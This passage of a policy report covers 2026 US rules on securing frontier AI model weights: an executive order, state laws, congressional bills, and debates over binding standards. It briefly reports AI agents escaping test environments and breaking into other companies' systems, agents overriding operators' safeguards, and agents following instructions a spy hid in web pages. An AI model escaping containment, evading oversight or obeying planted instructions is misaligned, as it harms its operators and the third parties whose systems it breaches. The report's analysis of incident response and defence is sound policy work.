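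Splitting the work is reasonable, since an expert on firmware may know little about fences or pumps, but real attacks can span both areas. Suppose a supplier's technician arrives to repair a cooling unit and plugs a laptop into the management network. The companion effort covers whether the technician should be in the building and whether the cooling unit is secure, while SP 800-239 covers whether the network accepts an unknown laptop. NIST could leave the technician out of both documents by assuming in each that the other covers the problem, so it will need to test the two together against attacks like this before combining them into one framework.

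## Autumn 2026: new federal guidance and the push for binding rules

While NIST worked on its data center documents, the White House took up the narrower problem of protecting a model that its developer shares with the government before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

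The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These terms protect a company's model from spies and careless staff inside the government. They don't require the developer to improve its own security, whereas the 2025 leasing clause set out how companies should protect weights.

The order does not define "access". If government testers send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the weights stay there, and the main risks are a stolen login or a leaked test result. If the developer hands over the weights, the agency has a second full copy to guard, and the order does not specify whether the agency must delete it after 30 days.

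The clause on trusted partners lets developers and the government choose the partners together but has no security terms of its own. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Few of them could guard a frontier model's weights, so they would presumably have to use the model remotely.

A May draft allowed 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The length of access matters for security as well as business. If outside access carried a 0.1 percent daily chance of theft (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 3 percent over 30 days and 9 percent over 90.

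The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. The order rules out using this section of it to create a mandatory license for new models.

### The unpublished framework

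The agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework that would put these terms into practice. The White House finalized it in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that officials had shared only high-level details with a handful of technology companies. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led a letter asking the government to publish the review process, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

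The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Conner listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models.

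The government has a good reason to keep its hacking test secret, because a developer who knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. That reason hardly applies to the rules for handling a shared model. Without seeing those rules, outsiders can't tell whether "appropriate" security means approval by two people and an isolated network, or just a signed confidentiality agreement.

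*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Any auditors who examine weight security will have no finished federal standard for frontier models to check it against.

### Guidance on incidents that AI agents cause

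In 2026, AI models left their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. That October, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but it may also be useful to companies that deploy such agents.

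The practices follow five stages. The last column shows where each stage fits in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0.

| Stage | Practices | Cybersecurity Framework function |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Govern, identify, protect |
| Detect | Monitoring; checking and securing the monitors | Detect |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; stopping the activity | Respond |
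| Recover | Confirming that containment works before resuming | Recover |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public | Parts of respond and recover |

Many of the individual recommendations also carry codes from the framework. One recommendation is to pay particular attention to the channels through which someone or something could copy a model's weights or run the model without monitoring. Its two codes stand for using knowledge of threats and weaknesses to rank risks, and for protecting networks from unauthorized access. A developer that already organizes its security around the framework can therefore assign this task to the teams doing that work. But the codes describe results without setting limits, so the developer still has to decide how much protection is enough.

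The recommendation on copies matters because a copy is equally hard to recall whether an agent or a spy made it. The October practices also address what agents may access, which SP 800-239 had not discussed.

However, the practices do not cover every way that an agent might help a thief. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. If an agent helps with a theft by following instructions that a spy hid in a web page, its actions count as instructed, and the developer would have to treat the theft as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction is reasonable for investigators, but a security team may not know at first whether the agent was following someone's instructions.

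### What three states require

The states have gone further than the federal government in making weight security a legal duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all the frameworks it examined require developers to protect their weights. It also found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest bills resembling existing industry practice had become law.

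| Law | Who is covered | Duty on weights | Who checks | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights | The attorney general can sue; no audit required | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, also with over $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's | A new state office oversees developers, and violations can lead to fines | January 1, 2027 |
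| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access | Independent auditors, every year | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

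These laws apply whether or not a developer sells to the government, unlike the defense contracting rules that Congress ordered in 2025. But none of the laws specifies a RAND security level or a class of attacker that the developer must be able to stop.

California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's wider exclusion of insiders in May 2025 might now require a public justification, though the company could still make the change.

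SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, which gives NIST's voluntary work some indirect legal weight. If NIST publishes an overlay for frontier training clusters, a developer in California could decline to use it, but would probably have to explain how its framework takes account of such standards.

California's reporting rule has a large gap because SB 53 counts the exfiltration of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If RAND's bribed engineer copies a model's weights and nobody is harmed right away, the company may never report the theft to the state, even though the thief can use the weights for years. The company may not even have broken a promise if its framework openly excludes insiders who have access to weights.

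California normally gives companies 15 days to report a qualifying incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York's shorter deadline would be better for warning other developers about a new method of attack.

Illinois's auditors could become the strictest check, but they will need a benchmark. If they can assess only whether a developer follows its own security plan, a company with a modest plan could pass more easily than one that promised to reach SL4 and narrowly fell short.

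### The bills in Congress

The House's 2026 work on frontier AI began with a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have required a developer's safety framework to describe how the company handles cybersecurity for "nonpublic" weights, according to Roll Call (2026). This wording is clearer than California's "unreleased", because a company can release a model to customers while keeping its weights secret. Inspectors licensed by CAISI would have checked compliance twice a year. The draft would also have required the Government Accountability Office to audit weight protections, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

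In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's duties grew with a developer's size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit.

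The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed unauthorized access to weights, changes to them and their exfiltration among the "critical safety incidents" that developers would have to report. Its definition of catastrophic risk included risks from how a developer stores or uses a model. A badly guarded checkpoint could therefore have counted as a catastrophic risk if its theft was likely to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

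Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and lawmakers have proposed two other bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compared the three bills in early December.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
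|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Require approval before a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |

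The debate over these bills has focused much more on what models might do than on who might steal them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, emphasizes the SAFE AI Act's safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and emergency power to stop dangerous models.

If the government blocks a model's release, the weights can still be stolen from the developer's servers, and thieves may want them more because nobody can buy access to the model. A law that lets the government keep a model off the market should therefore also require the developer to secure the weights. Otherwise, foreign spies could gain a capability that American defenders are not allowed to use.

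Oversight can also create new security problems. Evaluators who work inside a company become insiders, so the company has to control their access too. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bipartisan bill from July, would require companies to preserve model weights as evidence after certain incidents, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Investigators may need those copies, but each would need protection until the investigation ended.

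### The case for binding federal standards

In a letter on September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to give the government, "not AI companies", the power to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. The letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also asked for compulsory independent audits. Signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies.

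A binding rule would compensate for companies' weak incentives to prevent harm to outsiders. It would also keep a careful developer from falling behind a less careful rival, because both would have to meet the same standard.

Binding standards can be updated over time rather than fixed in a statute. An August proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would have the government revise its standards repeatedly, using industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent advice. Government examiners would check compliance, and accredited private inspectors would help only once there was a market of inspectors able to resist pressure from the companies.

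*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper with no named author, gives the most specific version of this argument. It compares AI with nuclear facilities, which the Energy Department sorts into hazard categories, and with laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under its proposal, NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define similar hazard levels for AI within six months, and each level would have its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards protect each model "from theft and misuse".

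The proposal would add a rule for deciding which level of protection each model needs, which RAND left out in 2024. Its timetable looks optimistic, since NIST needed more than two years for its supercomputer overlay. The comparison with nuclear material is also imperfect, because model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied over a network.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports legally requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff points to social media, where Congress left the companies to regulate themselves.

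### The case for guidance that can change quickly

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary measures, and Executive Order 14409 warns against "overly burdensome regulation". The October practices are also based on the assumption that new technical solutions will keep changing the details.

Even well-chosen numbers in a weight security rule can go out of date quickly. RAND's 2024 examples assumed compression to about four bits per weight. If the 1.15 bits that Brown and colleagues reached on a small model are possible on a frontier model, a thief would need less than a third of the time to extract the weights under a given cap on outgoing data. A company following voluntary guidance could lower its cap the next day, but one following a number in a statute might wait for Congress to change it.

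A mandatory system also needs tests and inspectors. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, supports federal rules and calls for institutions that can experiment and update standards as evidence improves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, replied that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It thought OpenAI had used single sentences to describe work that would take several years. If Congress required audits before anyone knew how to perform them, companies might get certificates that meant very little.

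Some in the industry also object to the burden. Critics of the June House draft complained about its "aggressive auditing regime" and the amount of data developers would have to share, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection to sharing data is partly about security, because a thief who obtained an auditor's files could learn where a company's defenses are weak.

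Anthropic circulated its own draft AI bill to lawmakers, and Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model even harder.

Speed is a weaker argument for voluntary guidance than it first appears. NIST's voluntary overlays for AI have repeatedly missed their dates, while the October practices came out within months of the incidents that prompted them. Staffing and the urgency of the problem probably affect how quickly a document is published more than whether it is binding. Congress could also avoid freezing technical limits in law by requiring companies to follow a standard that an agency updates.

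Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until mid-2028. Voluntary guidance could at least help them in the meantime.

### The case for direct government protection

Others think rules for companies miss the hardest part of the problem, which is that a private firm cannot defend itself against a leading state's intelligence service. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

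Government agencies have intelligence about foreign operations that no company can buy, and RAND thought reaching SL5 would probably require their help. A company might be unable to comply with a law that ordered it to reach SL5 alone.

The June memorandum NSPM-11 could give companies help with vetting staff, shared information, joint testing and technical support for securing their data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November 2025, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would have the NSA build a security framework for sensitive AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025).

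Government help has risks of its own. Intelligence agencies lose secrets too, so giving the government more secrets to protect would not automatically make them safer. Close protection could also give officials influence over a company's research and staff, and it might favor a few large developers over newcomers.

The government can both regulate developers and help them, and the right mix depends on the attacker. Developers already know how to do most of what RAND listed for SL3, so the government could reasonably require it and send auditors to check. Against the top-priority operations of leading states, it would make more sense to combine requirements with intelligence, testing and technical support, because companies need abilities that only a government has and would not gain them by being fined.
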